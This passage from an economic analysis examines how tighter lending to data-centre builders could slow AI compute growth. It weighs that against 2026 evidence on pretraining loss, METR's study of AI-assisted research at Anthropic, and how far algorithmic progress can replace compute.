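Tighter lending can also lower the growth rate itself if a builder's only source of new equity is its own profit. Suppose equipment earns 15% a year and debt costs 7%. With $5 of equipment per dollar of equity, the builder's equity grows by 47% a year. If lenders only allow $2, it grows by 23%, and the builder falls further behind its earlier path for as long as they stay cautious. A neocloud that can sell shares to new investors avoids this.

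Labs' compute can't keep growing fourfold a year for long, whatever lenders do, so finance probably affects when growth slows more than whether it does. Even as chips become more cost-effective, a lab has to triple its spending every year to quadruple its compute. Analysts expect the hyperscalers' capital spending to rise by only about 40% in 2027. The leading labs can grow faster than that by taking a larger share of the world's compute, but their share can't rise indefinitely.

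### Whether compute can explain the progress of 2026

A doubling time of 3.6 months means horizons grow tenfold a year. Under the model's old parameters, that would require compute to grow nearly fourteenfold a year. OpenAI roughly tripled its compute budget in 2026, which buys about four times as much compute after allowing for better chips. Anthropic came closer, spending more on compute in the third quarter of 2026 than in the whole first half. That is a pace of roughly eightfold a year, but some of the increase came from the high price of short-term capacity. Compute therefore didn't grow fast enough to explain the new trend on its own.

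An earlier acceleration had the same feature. Epoch AI finds that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. It also found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% around October 2024. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two were about equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning.

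Reinforcement learning initially used a tiny share of labs' compute, so a lab could expand it a hundredfold while the lab's total compute grew only fourfold. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as total compute.

The horizon figures also need some caution. Epoch AI found the acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, and METR's tasks are mostly software. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also says that models had nearly saturated its expanded task set by early 2026. The 3.6-month figure relies on newer and harder tasks, so part of the change since 2025 could come from the different tasks.

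### The sudden improvement in pretraining

In late November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, before reinforcement learning. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results of 13 models. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

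More compute can't plausibly account for a sevenfold speedup in AI progress. Even if each doubling of compute lowered loss by the same amount, a lab that had been quadrupling its compute every year would have to multiply it by about 16,000 a year to reduce loss seven times as fast. Under standard scaling laws it would need even more, because each doubling reduces loss by less than the one before.

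The slow period may be the more unusual of the two. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A forum user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once, using computing capacity it had already built up. Averaged over the whole period since GPT-3.5, loss fell by roughly 0.05 a year, only about twice the early rate.

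That explanation fits the public record well, and it makes model quality a poor guide to compute growth. A lab with unused capacity can improve its models quickly during a credit shock, while technical problems can stall a lab whose compute is growing. If 2026 was a catch-up, progress should slow once the backlog is gone.

The break may be partly an artefact of measurement. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord doubts the way OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI concedes that its test dataset is small. Two broader capability indices show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to differences in how much models benefit from writing longer answers.

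Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, as Anthropic's chief science officer stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Work done after pretraining can account for a large part of progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models with equal pretraining loss and found that they still improved about 52% as fast as the best open models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If a compute shortage stopped pretraining from improving, progress might therefore continue at about half the pace, provided labs still had enough compute for reinforcement learning.

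### AI-assisted research at Anthropic

METR's most direct evidence comes from the 11 weeks its staff spent at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it.

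The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

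*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a blogger's comment thread that was still running in late 2026, offers a simpler explanation, which is that Anthropic may just have got its gains from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same about a year later. If AI assistance had caused Anthropic's acceleration, it is odd that the industry's best scores haven't sped up a second time. METR accepts that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, so the disagreement is mostly about what kept progress fast through 2026. The redactions cover the evidence on that.

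Compute may also deserve more of the credit than METR gives it. The finding concerns training compute, while Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, looks at compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which:

software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes researchers four times as productive. If research compute stays the same, software progress speeds up 2.1-fold. But researchers with four times as many ideas need more chips to test them, so a sensible lab would expand research compute. If compute also grows fourfold, progress speeds up fourfold. On this account, AI assistance accounts for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%, which would reduce METR's figure from 80% to 44%.

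The weak point is that extra research compute gets more expensive as a lab takes more of it. That compute has to come from new chips or be diverted from training and serving customers. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, AI's share would return to 80% if the cost of extra compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Given the high rents of autumn 2026, a steep rise is plausible, though probably not that steep.

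What would happen without the extra compute matters more to lenders and builders than how credit for the progress is divided. In Tadepalli's example, AI assistance still doubles the pace of software progress at a lab that can't finance more chips, but the lab loses almost half the speed it could have reached with them.

### How far better algorithms and AI researchers can replace compute

Whitfill and colleagues assume in their equations that algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute for experiments. They acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed number of chips. The main uncertainty in applying their results to 2026 is whether that assumption still holds.

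Changing it makes a large difference. The table shows how much more slowly the time horizon would grow if the growth rate of compute halved. The first two results come from Whitfill and colleagues. The other two use their estimate that algorithms became 3.5 times as efficient each year, and assume that compute would otherwise grow fourfold.

| How algorithms improve | Fall in the horizon's growth rate |
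|---|---|
| Only through experiments that need compute | 50% |
| Through experiments and a growing research staff | About 45% |
| At the old rate, however much compute there is | 26% |
| At three times the old rate, however much compute there is | 13% |

By the same reasoning, the eight-month delay from smaller loans would shrink to about four months if algorithms kept improving at the old rate despite slower growth in computing capacity. The 3.5-fold estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about twofold to 37-fold.

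Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment, works out what the bottom row would require in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grows no faster than before and capability grows twice as fast, algorithms must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need compute to run experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress through labour alone takes nine times as much labour.

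Cotra estimates four to nine times as much, and perhaps ten times by now, because new ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. The similarity between these figures is only weak evidence, because people are poor judges of their own productivity. The calculation also implies that replacing compute with labour gets harder over time, since the gain from AI has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new speed.

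Some economists hold that if only one input to research speeds up, the other soon limits progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees evidence against the strong form of this view: research labour at Anthropic sped up and progress doubled, even though growth in compute did not speed up. Davidson thinks compute could still become the limit somewhat later. If Tadepalli is right that research compute also expanded a great deal, even Davidson's qualified conclusion is too strong.

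METR reported no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. The finding also concerns a lab whose compute is growing rapidly. A lab that had just lost its financing could hit a bottleneck much sooner.

Better algorithms and more compute can also depend on each other. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Combined, the two made training about 44 times as efficient over six years, or a little under twice as efficient each year. Patel and Han argue that many new designs were valuable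 mainly because they made very large training runs possible. If compute grew more slowly, a lab would gain less from research on such designs.

Some methods also save more compute in bigger runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. If compute stopped growing, labs would never see the larger gain. Davidson expects this to matter little, because labs probably measure efficiency every few months, and their compute grows by only a small multiple in that time. In another hypothetical example, holding compute fixed lowers a measured yearly efficiency gain from about threefold to 2.5-fold.

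The 50% result looks too pessimistic for a lab like Anthropic in late 2026, and 13% looks too optimistic because that result depends on the assumption that researchers can do without extra experiments. A fall of a quarter to a half is a reasonable guess. It would be smaller if AI systems learned to choose better experiments rather than just running more.

### Moving compute from customers to research

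A lab that is short of compute for research can use some of the compute that serves its customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic used a little under a third of its compute to serve customers. Moving all of that share to research would have increased its research compute by about 43%, equal to only three months of growth if compute quadruples each year. Moving half would have added less than two months' worth.

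Moving compute from customers to research gives a lab a one-time gain, but the lab loses the revenue that persuades investors and suppliers to finance its next cluster. A lab with very rich backers might accept that for a while. In a credit squeeze, most labs would more likely protect their paying customers, and research would then lose a larger share of its compute than the lab as a whole. For example, if a lab plans to use 30% of its compute for customers and the rest for research, but ends up with 10% less than planned, keeping all its customers means cutting research compute by 14%.

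Raising prices is a gentler way to free chips for research, because some customers use less while the lab keeps most of its revenue. But in a price war like that of autumn 2026, the only lab to raise prices could lose more customers than it wanted to.

### Why the effect takes a year or more to appear

A credit shock affects AI models as slowly as it affects rents, because chips on order still arrive and builders finish projects that are already funded. The lenders in Anthropic's $34.5 billion chip deal, for example, will keep paying for new racks into 2027. A campus that can't get a loan today might not have opened until 2028 or later even with one.

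Training adds to the delay. A very large training run usually takes three or four months, according to outside estimates that gw cites, and the lab then needs time for reinforcement learning and testing. If tighter credit in autumn 2026 reduces the number of chips entering service in the second half of 2027, the first models to be weaker or delayed as a result would appear around the beginning of 2028. The effect of slower algorithmic progress would take longer to appear, because the lab would first have to miss discoveries it would otherwise have made.

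The rapid progress of 2026 doesn't show that tighter credit is harmless, because labs made that progress with capacity that builders had mostly financed before credit tightened. Even in 2028 the effect may be hard to see, since AI-assisted research could speed progress up enough to hide the drag from slower growth in compute.

Recovery would also be slow. If lenders returned in 2028 because compute had become scarce, the data centres they financed would take another year or more to open, so two years without lending could affect AI models until the end of the decade.
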